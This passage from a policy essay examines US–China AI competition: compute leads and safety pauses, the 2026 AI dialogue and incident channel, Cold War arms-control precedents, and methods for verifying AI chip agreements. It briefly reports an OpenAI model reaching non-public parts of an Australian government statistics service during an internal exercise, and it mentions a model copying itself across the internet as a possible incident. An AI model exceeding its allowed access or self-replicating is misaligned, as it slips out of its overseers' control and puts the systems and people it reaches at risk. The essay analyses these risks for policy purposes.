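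These delays were shorter than anything in Amodei's example, and the company made them because something had already gone wrong. Cancelling a release also doesn't stop a company from using a model in its own research, which is what worries people who fear recursive self-improvement. Holding a model back protects the public from misuse, but it may give a company's researchers a stronger assistant than anyone else has, as Anthropic's staff had for some weeks with Mythos Preview.

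Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who thinks no company has solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

### Spending a lead that belongs to several companies

A company can use only its own lead, and its nearest rival is usually American. In July 2026 OpenAI's best model was only one point behind Anthropic's on the Artificial Analysis index. If Anthropic had paused for six months, OpenAI would have passed it almost at once. The United States would have kept most of its lead over China, but its most capable AI would have come from a company that had not paused. The pause might have made Anthropic's models safer while having little effect on the risk from other companies' models.

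Each American company's advantage over its Chinese counterpart is also smaller than the national advantage. Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much compute as China, but that one leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese equivalent. At 24-fold annual growth, a ratio of 9 gives a lead of about eight months and a ratio of 3.5 gives less than five. Patel's figures put the company ratio at 25 to 50 for most Chinese companies, so the comparison is uncertain. Still, a country whose compute is split among competing companies can have a large advantage that none of them can use alone.

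Amodei acknowledged the problem in 2025 but argued that a law could slow American companies together because they all have to obey it, whereas no authority stands above the United States and China. He thought the threat of legislation could also make careless companies behave better. A private agreement to hold back products might break competition law, and Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is also more hopeful about domestic regulation than about international restraint, though fairly pessimistic in absolute terms.

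A law that slowed everyone could favour whoever was in front when it took effect. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. Karpf accepts that commercial racing leads to the worst outcomes but doubts that the industry should be allowed to police itself. Two of Anthropic's competitors, OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk, responded favourably to the proposal, which suggests that they didn't see it mainly as a trick. Limits on how companies use their compute would be harder to turn against one company than risk assessments would. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could abuse risk assessments to punish a company it disliked, since nobody could prove that the assessor was biased.

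### What caution costs

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander disputes the argument, often made by opponents of AI regulation, that safety rules would make America lose to China. The main American safety bills ask large companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. He estimated that the tests might cost $25 million, compared with $25 billion to $75 billion to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would raise the total to about 1 percent of training costs. He added another 1 percent for the next round of proposals, such as outside audits. By these estimates, a tenfold American advantage in compute would shrink to about 9.8-fold.

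At 24-fold yearly growth, that reduction costs

ln(10 / 9.8) / ln(24) ≈ 0.006 years,

or a little over two days of lead. Alexander compares this with proposals to sell China large numbers of advanced chips, which could have cut the American advantage to about twofold. By the same formula, going from 10 to 2 would cost six months.

His argument is convincing for rules of this kind, but it doesn't show that a slowdown is cheap. Stopping all progress for six months at that growth rate is equivalent to dividing the American compute advantage by

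24^0.5 ≈ 4.9,

which is about the same loss as selling the chips. Alexander himself accepts that strict safety rules could matter if they arrived when China had solved its chip shortage, which he expects sometime in the 2030s.

Parrack thinks American companies could slow down substantially without falling behind, because their advantage consists mostly of chips. He estimates that an American company with 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese rival can do research about 1.9 times as fast, which means research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. Such a company could match its rival's research speed with 29 percent (1/3.5) of the compute it would use at full speed, and use the rest for safety and customers. The calculation assumes that the two companies' models start out equally good.

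The AI Futures Project's 5 percent limit is stricter. The team assumes that published safety work would help capabilities about as much as another 5 percent, which makes 10 percent in all. If Chinese companies spent 60 percent of their smaller supply on research and development, the comparison would be

3.5 × 10% = 0.35 for the American company and 1 × 60% = 0.6 for the Chinese one.

The American company would do less research than its rival, and its lead would gradually shrink. A government could start with the strict limit and loosen it as China narrowed the gap.

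Compute is also useful after training. Parrack argues that if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies. If China used half its compute for research and one American company used the same amount, the United States would have (9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else. If three American companies each used that amount, it would have 15 times as much.

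### Objections to the strategy

Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up, and says that Anthropic has at times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and how a small advantage in models becomes military domination. Export controls partly avoid speeding up the race because they widen the gap without making American companies hurry. But they leave Bauschard's questions open, and a hostile follower that is far behind may be the most willing to take risks.

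Anthropic argues that a close race would be worse, because companies would skip safety tests and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also argues that safety practices are weaker in China, noting that only three of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. Those companies were already behind, so the figure can't show whether falling further behind would make them more or less careful.

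Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights, copy methods or distill models, and IFP thinks American companies can't yet keep a determined foreign government from stealing weights. If so, a company that spent six months making its most dangerous model safe could find an unsafe copy running in China. The usual reply is that slowing down gives companies time to improve their security before they have anything so dangerous to steal. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down while rapidly improving security could even lengthen the lead at the most important stage. This would require companies to improve security during the slowdown, which a law that limited only training would not make them do.

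The objection best supported by the companies' record is that the pause never comes. A company loses the most by stopping when it has the most valuable model in the world, and a rival a few weeks behind always gives it a reason to delay the pause. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the argument that politicians would hear. The AI Futures Project replies that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, and that China might choose to slow down as well. It also proposes practising before the danger arrives, with a trial rule that companies use 5 to 20 percent of their compute for published safety research. Officials who had already checked a company's use of compute could enforce a stricter limit much sooner. But neither practice nor a law guarantees that a president would apply the limit during a race.

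### AGI in 2027 and in 2032

If AGI arrives in 2027, the United States will probably have a lead it could use to pause. Rhodium Group's compute ratios for that year, 6 to 12, imply a lead of about seven to nine months at the fast growth rate, and Chinese companies' reliance on American models might extend a pause to about a year. Almost nothing else would be ready. Outside evaluators began work inside Anthropic only in October 2026, Amodei's law is an outline, and security is weak. Washington would have to turn that outline into a working limit within months or ask rival companies to stop voluntarily. The pause might still be very valuable because researchers would have the models they most need to study.

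By 2032 the United States could have five more years of safety research, tested rules and better security, but its lead might be much smaller. Amodei said in 2025 that China would probably catch up in chips in 10 to 15 years, but he called this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period by 2030 at the latest. It would matter if AGI arrived in 2032. Rhodium's ratios for 2030, from 3 to 17, imply a lead of four to 19 months, depending partly on how fast AI is improving. Chinese companies with more chips would also do more of their own research, so stopping American progress would slow them less and add fewer of the extra months that the AI Futures Project counts on.

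A pause in 2027 would not necessarily reduce the lead available in 2032. If both countries learn the same methods, the lead depends on the compute ratio at the time, so American companies that kept buying chips during a slowdown could rebuild it once they returned to full speed. They could pay for those chips by continuing to serve customers, as they would under the AI Futures Project's proposals. Slowing down too early would then do fairly little harm to the lead, unless China used the time to discover methods that it kept secret.

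A strategy that relies on having a lead in 2032 would therefore depend mostly on what happens to chips before then. With a ratio of 17 and slow progress, American companies could spend a year on safety and still be ahead. With a ratio of 3 and fast progress, a four-month pause would use up the lead, and a longer one would require China to slow down too.

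## What the two governments say and have agreed

If the American lead is only a few months when AGI is close, a pause longer than that would need China to slow down too. The two governments have not publicly discussed anything like that. By December 2026 they had agreed to talk about AI, to warn each other of serious incidents and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. An American official had also reported an agreement on military AI. How much further they could go depends partly on whether both are trying to reach AGI first.

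### Are both governments racing to AGI?

American companies are openly racing to build AGI, but the American government's stated aim is broader. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, opens by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. Most of the plan concerns deregulation, data centres, power supply and sales of American AI abroad. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, but private companies are still the ones trying to build it.

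Beijing's plans are mostly about using AI. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to pay attention to AGI. Since then the leadership has put more weight on applications. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should rely on itself in AI and direct it strongly toward practical uses. That August, the State Council's AI+ Initiative set adoption targets for new smart devices and AI agents of over 70 percent by 2027 and over 90 percent by 2030. China could meet those targets with models several months behind the frontier.

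In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin argues that the two countries are pursuing different goals. He is a fellow at the Asia Society and spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China. He notes that ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has more than 100 million daily users and that China installs 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots. He also doubts that Beijing planned the spread of Chinese open models. Alibaba released its models to sell cloud services, DeepSeek to attract researchers, and MiniMax to get developers to build on its work. Alibaba is now debating whether free models cost it too much revenue.

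Some observers think Beijing is deliberately following, which is cheaper because American companies pay for the failed experiments and Chinese companies copy what works. The steady lag of about six months fits this view, but it fits equally well with a country that is trying to lead and doesn't have enough chips. Beijing's treatment of the H200 is better evidence because it involved a choice. When Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the chip to China, the Chinese government made its companies get approval to buy it. A government that expected AGI to decide the US–China competition by 2028 would hardly have done that, but one that expected AGI in the 2030s might have, because it would want its own chip industry by then. The decision therefore suggests that Beijing isn't in a hurry, but it doesn't show that it has no interest in superintelligence.

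Some people believe that China is seeking superintelligence, and leaders of Chinese AI companies have said that they are. Graylin concedes that the state can redirect these companies, and notes that it recently pushed leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. One contributor to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists, thinks that Beijing sees AI agents as a chance to leapfrog the United States. A secret national project is possible, but it would need a great many chips, and Huawei's largest known site is small by American standards. The public evidence fits a government that is not racing now and companies that would like to but lack the chips. That could change within months if Beijing decided to pool the chips it has.

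Graylin describes the situation as a stag hunt, or trust dilemma, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. He says the United States is chasing the stag, superintelligence, by itself, while China collects hares by putting AI into factories and hospitals. The comparison is flawed because American companies don't need Chinese help to build superintelligence. It works better if the stag is *safe* superintelligence, which one careless country could spoil for both. Graylin wants both countries to concentrate on practical uses first and pursue superintelligence together once they understand its risks better, which is possible only if AGI arrives late.

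If Beijing isn't racing, the United States could slow down at less risk, but Beijing would also have less to give up in return. It could promise not to start a national project, or it could restrict the release of its companies' most dangerous models. It mainly wants Washington to end the chip controls, which American officials have kept out of the talks.

### The record of talks

| Meeting | What the two sides agreed | What they left open |
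|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | nothing beyond holding the meeting | whether to meet again |
| Lima, November 2024 | humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | any way to check, and all other weapons |
| Beijing, May 2026 | new talks on AI safety | the date and the agenda |
| Washington, September 2026 | a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents | what counts as an incident, and who answers |
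| Shenzhen, November 2026 | an action plan for stable relations; by the American account, human involvement in military AI decisions | a joint text on AI |

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping arranged the Geneva talks when they met in California in November 2023. Tarun Chhabra, then a White House official and now at Anthropic, helped lead the American side. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side complained about American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement.

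The Lima commitment is narrow, but both governments published it, so neither can easily deny it. It covers only the decision to launch nuclear weapons, leaving each side free to use AI in the systems that warn leaders of an attack. It also required little of either government, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. About two weeks after the commitment, the Biden administration restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

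Official talks on AI did not resume until 2026. The two governments agreed to start a new round on AI safety at the Beijing summit of 13 to 15 May, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This gives Washington a reason to talk even without trust, though Beijing can hope to learn the same things about the United States. Donald Trump said on the way home that AI guardrails and H200 chips were both on the agenda, which The Next Web (2026) interpreted as more a procedural signal than a policy.

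The leaders also gave the relationship a new name in Beijing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) calls it "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a "mutually useful ambiguity" in the two governments' accounts, with Washington advertising deals and Beijing advertising a doctrine. The ambiguity matters for the AI talks because they are part of this relationship, and Beijing attaches conditions to it. In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump that the United States must do the right thing on Taiwan to avoid serious trouble. Beijing has suspended talks over Taiwan before, including nuclear arms control discussions in July 2024, two months after Geneva, in protest at American arms sales to the island.

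#### The September dialogue and the incident channel

On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry later called the exchange on AI in that round of trade talks the two sides' first dialogue on AI under the trade mechanism (Global Times (2026), *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). Diplomats and security officials had led the earlier AI talks in Geneva. Moving the talks to trade officials gives them a regular schedule and the attention of both leaders, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt them.

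Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He urged Trump to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) briefly announced an AI dialogue, with its next round in November, and a channel for incidents. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

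It is a little odd that China, which is behind, asked for more safeguards than the United States. Xi may be worried about AI, or he may want rules that slow the United States. The rules would also burden Chinese companies less than American ones, because the Chinese government already reviews AI models before public release.

The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the leaders had chosen that term over "artificial intelligence", while China's foreign ministry calls it the AI Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so its officials aren't necessarily discussing AI that surpasses humans at everything. A promise about "SI" may cover ordinary software or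 have no definite scope.

Bessent said either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its models, but neither has publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what the recipient of an alert should do. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The agreement does not make clear whether Washington would have had to tell Beijing about an incident in June 2026, when an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise. No American or Chinese system was the target, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

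Chinese negotiators seem to want more detail. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media account of China's state broadcaster, listed three possible topics for the November round: defining and grading serious risks; agreeing which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report; and bringing more countries into the discussion. Bessent's list overlapped only partly with this one. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

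Definitions alone would not make governments report incidents. A government that admits an incident reveals something about its companies' models and gives the other side an argument for new restrictions. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them, so a Chinese official would have reason to hesitate before sending him proof. Incidents that threaten both countries, such as a model copying itself across the internet, are the most likely to be reported, because the reporting government would need help.

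An incident channel also works only after something has gone wrong. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the governments should next discuss what a developer must do before it releases a powerful system. He thinks one obstacle is the belief, now American policy, that guardrails could weaken American leadership. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that leadership.

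It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met in Shenzhen, Caixin still described the round as set for that month, and neither government seems to have announced one by early December. Officials may have met quietly, since China's commerce ministry disclosed the September exchange only afterwards, in a briefing on trade. The governments may also count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

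#### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Accounts of what they agreed about AI differ a good deal. According to Xinhua's official report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report presents this as Xi's view, not as a joint commitment. The agreement it describes is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It also reports that Trump proposed more cooperation on farm goods, energy and superintelligence.

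The next day, on American television, Bessent described a more specific agreement. He said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This second version allows much more, because a general could order an attack and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. The first version would forbid that if "involved" means that a person approves each decision, but Bessent didn't define the word.

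If Beijing confirmed either version, the commitment would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear weapons. So far the commitment is known only from one American official's account of a conversation. Xi's remarks about human control are consistent with it but don't mention the armed forces.

The evidence for "minimum guardrails" is weaker still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish them, but BigGo is a news aggregator, and neither the Xinhua report nor Bessent's interview contains the phrase. The article also reported that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest, without defining it. Trump rejected global rules for AI the same day, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), so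 any guardrails he had in mind were presumably ones that each government would apply to itself.

### Chip controls and cooperation

Washington filed its rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting and put Megaspeed on its Entity List four days after the meeting. Chinese officials and commentators call this contradictory. A few days before the rule, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomed talks on AI but objected that Washington was urging cooperation while restricting technology exports.

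China's commerce ministry took Amodei's essay on pacing AI as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony" in the field. Stan's article, which uses the phrase "Cold War script" in its headline, also describes the responses of three Chinese researchers in the Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts that pacing AI will eventually need China's cooperation, yet wants to widen the American lead first. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". The ministry responded to a private citizen as though he spoke for the White House, but the administration's actions on chips two months later were close to what he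 had proposed.

Supporters of the controls can argue that Washington could offer to relax them in return for Chinese commitments on safety. Washington has traded the controls before, when it let Nvidia resume H20 sales to restart Chinese shipments of vital minerals. It has not tried a similar trade for AI safety, and Bessent left chips out of his September proposal. Apart from the minerals trade, the controls have so far served to slow China down.

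The value of that leverage depends on when Washington uses it. Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 give a rough measure. If Chinese chip production is weak, moving from strict to lenient American policy lowers the compute ratio from 17 to 5, and if it is strong, from 5 to 3. At sixfold yearly growth in effective compute, China would gain

ln(17 / 5) / ln(6) ≈ 0.68 years, or about eight months,

in the first case, and

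ln(5 / 3) / ln(6) ≈ 0.29 years, or between three and four months,

in the second. If Chinese factories do well, American negotiators will have less than half as much to offer in 2030, and probably less again each year after that. Bessent thinks China is still "probably many years behind" in building its own chips, but he also noted that it had ordered few H200s. An offer of chips is worth less to a government that is already turning them down.

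Washington must also be able to deliver what it offers. It has changed its chip rules twice in a year, and Congress may write some of the controls into law, which would leave a president with less to bargain with.

Some evidence supports the argument that the controls destroy trust. China used the Geneva talks to complain about American restrictions, and no follow-up talks took place for more than two years, though the change of US president may better explain that gap. Graylin thinks the controls also reduce American influence over time, because China has less to lose if the two countries have separate chip industries. He writes that "every diplomatic channel closed over chips is a safety conversation not happening."

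But recent events do not show channels closing. Chinese officials attended talks on AI in Manhattan six days after the commerce ministry attacked Amodei's essay, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after Washington tightened the rules. The 2024 nuclear statement came while controls were strict, and the loosening of January 2026 led to no visible Chinese commitment on AI. The controls evidently don't prevent the two governments from making promises that require little of them.

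A promise to slow down would require a large sacrifice, and export controls could be a serious obstacle to it. To check such a promise, each side would need to know roughly how many advanced chips the other has and where they are. China has an estimated 700,000 H100-equivalents of restricted Nvidia chips, most of them presumably smuggled. Telling American inspectors where those chips are would help Washington find out how they got there and cut off the supply, so Beijing has a good reason to refuse such openness while the controls are in force. Washington could offer an amnesty for chips already in China, and it would lose little by doing so, since it can't get them back.

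Controls and cooperation might therefore work best in sequence, with the United States imposing strict rules first and offering to relax them later, while China still needs foreign chips. American officials would have to decide what they want in exchange, and nothing they have made public suggests that they have.

### The political calendar

Whether AGI arrives in 2027 or the early 2030s also affects who would be negotiating. The table is based on both countries keeping to their usual timetables.

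| If AGI arrives in | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Trump, facing a Democratic Congress | Xi, with the 21st Party Congress in the autumn |
| 2028 | Trump's last full year, with an election in November | the leadership chosen in 2027 |
| 2029–2031 | a new president | the leadership chosen in 2027 |
| 2032 | an election in November | the 22nd Party Congress in the autumn |

Trump and Xi would at least know each other in 2027. They met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may decide what happens when their trade truce ends on 10 January 2027. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Both could act quickly in a crisis. However, 2027 is an awkward year for Xi to make visible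 concessions to Washington because the Party Congress, which chooses China's top leadership every five years, meets that year. The Democrats, who won Congress in the 2026 midterms, could investigate any deal, and a treaty would need their votes because it requires two-thirds of the Senate.

The US constitution bars Trump from running in 2028, so a new president will take office in January 2029 and could drop an informal agreement on the first day. The dialogue that Biden started in Geneva and his AI Diffusion Rule both ended after the presidency changed in 2025. Candidates in 2028 will also have little to gain from sounding friendly to China. The best years for a lasting agreement are probably 2029 to 2031, when a new president will have time to carry it out and Beijing will be between party congresses.

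Autumn 2032 will be a bad time for diplomacy because both countries will be choosing leaders. US presidential elections are held every four years and Chinese Party Congresses every five, so they fall in the same year every 20 years. This last happened in 2012, when the Party Congress opened two days after Barack Obama's re-election. Xi will be 79 in 2032, and if he is still in power, his succession may occupy Beijing more than any foreign agreement.

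If AGI follows Automated Coder by a year, Halstead's forecast implies about a 24 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2028, while Trump is still president, and a 52 percent chance in 2029–2034. So an agreement between Trump and Xi would probably have to outlast at least one leader's time in office to be in force when AGI arrives. An incident channel would be more likely to last that long than an understanding between two presidents if it had permanent staff on both sides who had handled small incidents together for several years. As of December 2026, neither government has announced who will staff the channel.

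## Past arms agreements and studies of verification

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons for more than 40 years, from when only the United States had the bomb until the two were roughly level. Their record gives some idea of whether Washington and Beijing would find it easier to agree on AI once China had caught up. In theory they should, because a country that is behind doesn't want to sign a freeze that keeps it there, and a country that is ahead has less to give up once its lead has shrunk.

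### Agreements at different balances

| Case | Balance | What the two sides agreed | How each side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | only the US had atomic bombs | nothing | the plan included international inspectors |
| Hotline, June 1963 | US far ahead, with roughly seven times as many warheads | a direct line between the capitals | nothing to check |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, August 1963 | as above | no nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space or under water | its own instruments, which could pick up fallout from abroad |
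| SALT I, May 1972 | near parity | limits on missile defences and a five-year freeze on missile launchers | its own satellites |
| INF Treaty, December 1987 | near parity | no land-based missiles of intermediate range | inspectors, and a sensor at a factory gate |

In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium mines. The United States would give up its few bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy its bombs first and discuss controls later. The American plan would have stopped the Soviet programme while the United States still had its bombs and the knowledge to make more. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

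The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline and the partial test ban within two months of each other in 1963, despite the large American lead in nuclear weapons. Both agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis, when urgent messages had taken hours to reach the other capital. The hotline didn't restrict either side's weapons. The test ban restricted them a little, but both sides could still test underground. Washington wanted inspectors to investigate suspicious tremors, which might be either tests or earthquakes, and asked for seven visits a year. Moscow offered three at most, so the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty.

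SALT I fits the idea that parity helps rivals reach arms agreements. In 1964 the United States proposed a similar freeze, which would have left the Soviet Union behind, and Moscow refused. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more missile launchers, though the United States still had more warheads. But the means of checking had also changed. The 1964 proposal required inspections that neither side really wanted, while by 1972 satellites could count the launchers. The negotiators limited silos and submarines, which satellites could see, rather than the missiles inside them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, credit satellites for the agreement. These two cases can't show whether the agreement needed satellites, parity or both.

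Rivals have also signed treaties that set unequal limits. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British one. Twelve years later, it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. This suggests that unequal limits may be possible but hard to maintain.

A few famous treaties can't settle the question, because a handful picked from decades of negotiation can fit more than one theory. The leaders were different each time, and the Cuban missile crisis probably did more to bring about the 1963 agreements than the nuclear balance did. The cases do suggest that a large gap is a bigger obstacle to sweeping agreements than to modest ones. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026, while China was behind, resembles the 1963 hotline. A cap on computing power would be more like SALT I.

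Parity can also change what the stronger side wants. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), successful agreements have usually served several purposes at once, including disarmament, stability and advantage over the rival. Coe and Vaynman cite research finding that the United States favoured limits on the types of weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. Washington has little reason to cap AI chips while American companies have far more of them than Chinese companies do. If Chinese chip factories did very well in the early 2030s, Washington might begin to favour a cap.

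AI differs from missiles in ways that make past arms agreements a weaker guide. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that governments don't want to limit the valuable civilian ones. For AI the overlap is nearly complete, since a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions and to train a more dangerous model. Private companies own most of those chips. A thief who copies a finished model has everything the owner has, whereas a thief who steals the plans for a warhead still has to build it. Better methods also let the same chips do more every year, so a limit that is safe when governments sign it may not be safe three years later.

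### Why countries refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman argue that rivals rarely agree to limit their arms because inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also see things that would help their own country win a war or an arms race. Without that risk, two rivals could both hold back and keep the same balance for less money, and each could remove the other's fear of cheating by letting inspectors go anywhere.

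In their model, a country that secretly works on a banned weapon succeeds in each period with probability *λ*. If it hasn't succeeded, the other side catches it with probability *τ*. *G* is the cheater's gain from success compared with being caught, *k* is the cost of one period of cheating, and *S* is what the deal saves the two countries together. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the deal can deter cheating if

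[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

The left side is what the cheater risks losing, and the right side is what it hopes to gain. With made-up values of 5 for *S*, 20 for *G* and 0.5 for *k*, a 22 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating that has a 10 percent chance of success in each period. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the chance of detection has to be 63 percent. AI that sped up its own development would make cheating succeed faster, so inspectors would need to be much better at detecting it in the last years before AGI.

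Letting inspectors in raises *τ*. But beyond some level of openness, the inspecting country would benefit more from using what it had learned than from keeping the agreement. If that level is too low to deter cheating, no agreement is possible, even though both countries would gain from one.

Coe and Vaynman tested this account on arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. In the 1990s Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the security office that had concealed its weapons programmes. It had suspended those programmes by 1996, but the same office also guarded Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated inspection teams while helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections of its forces because inspectors would have seen how weak its defences were. The great powers did limit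 battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could count them.

The negotiators of the INF Treaty found ways to verify compliance while limiting what inspectors could learn. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that the same access would expose American stealth technology to Soviet inspectors. The two sides settled on much narrower inspections. One Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a permitted one that looked very similar. American engineers designed a sensor for the factory gate that measured part of each missile through its closed container, so inspectors could tell the two apart without learning the permitted missile's secrets.

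An inspector in an AI data centre could learn secrets worth billions of dollars, such as a model's weights or the methods used to train it. The United States has more of these secrets to lose while its models are better. China has more to lose from inspectors listing its chips, since many are presumably smuggled. Both risks could shrink by the early 2030s if Chinese methods catch up with American ones and China makes more of its own chips. But armies and intelligence agencies will probably be using AI much more by then. If they share data centres with the companies that train frontier models, governments would resist inspections there, as Iraq resisted inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces.

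### Ways to check an AI agreement

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors must check both that each country used its declared chips as it said it did and that it has no large undeclared collection of chips. The readiness estimates below come mainly from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026).

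| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | declared chips that disappear | unregistered chips, and what registered chips are doing | under a year to set up (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Data-centre inspection | extra or missing chips at a declared site | undeclared sites, and most of what the chips compute | possible at once if the host agrees (Scher and Thiergart) |
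| Location check built into a chip | a chip that has moved to another country | chips in transit or storage | about a year (Avellar) |
| Secure processor attached to a chip | a job that differs from the declared one | chips without the device | two to five years, or under two for one version (Scher and Thiergart) |
| Records of training runs | false claims about how a model was trained | work on chips that the records leave out | pilots only |
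| Whistleblowers and interviews | almost any violation that staff know about | violations by a few loyal staff | available now (Baker and colleagues) |

According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a registry is easier to start for AI chips than for most goods because TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced chips. Inspectors could record the chips as they leave the factory, then visit data centres to count them and install cameras. Remote video tours would be cheaper, but Avellar warns that an owner could stage them or use AI to fake the footage.

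The location check depends on how fast signals travel, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of Singapore and can't be in Shanghai. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so the check no longer works if somebody extracts the key and uses it elsewhere. Avellar recommends this as a cheap first check, followed by a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong.

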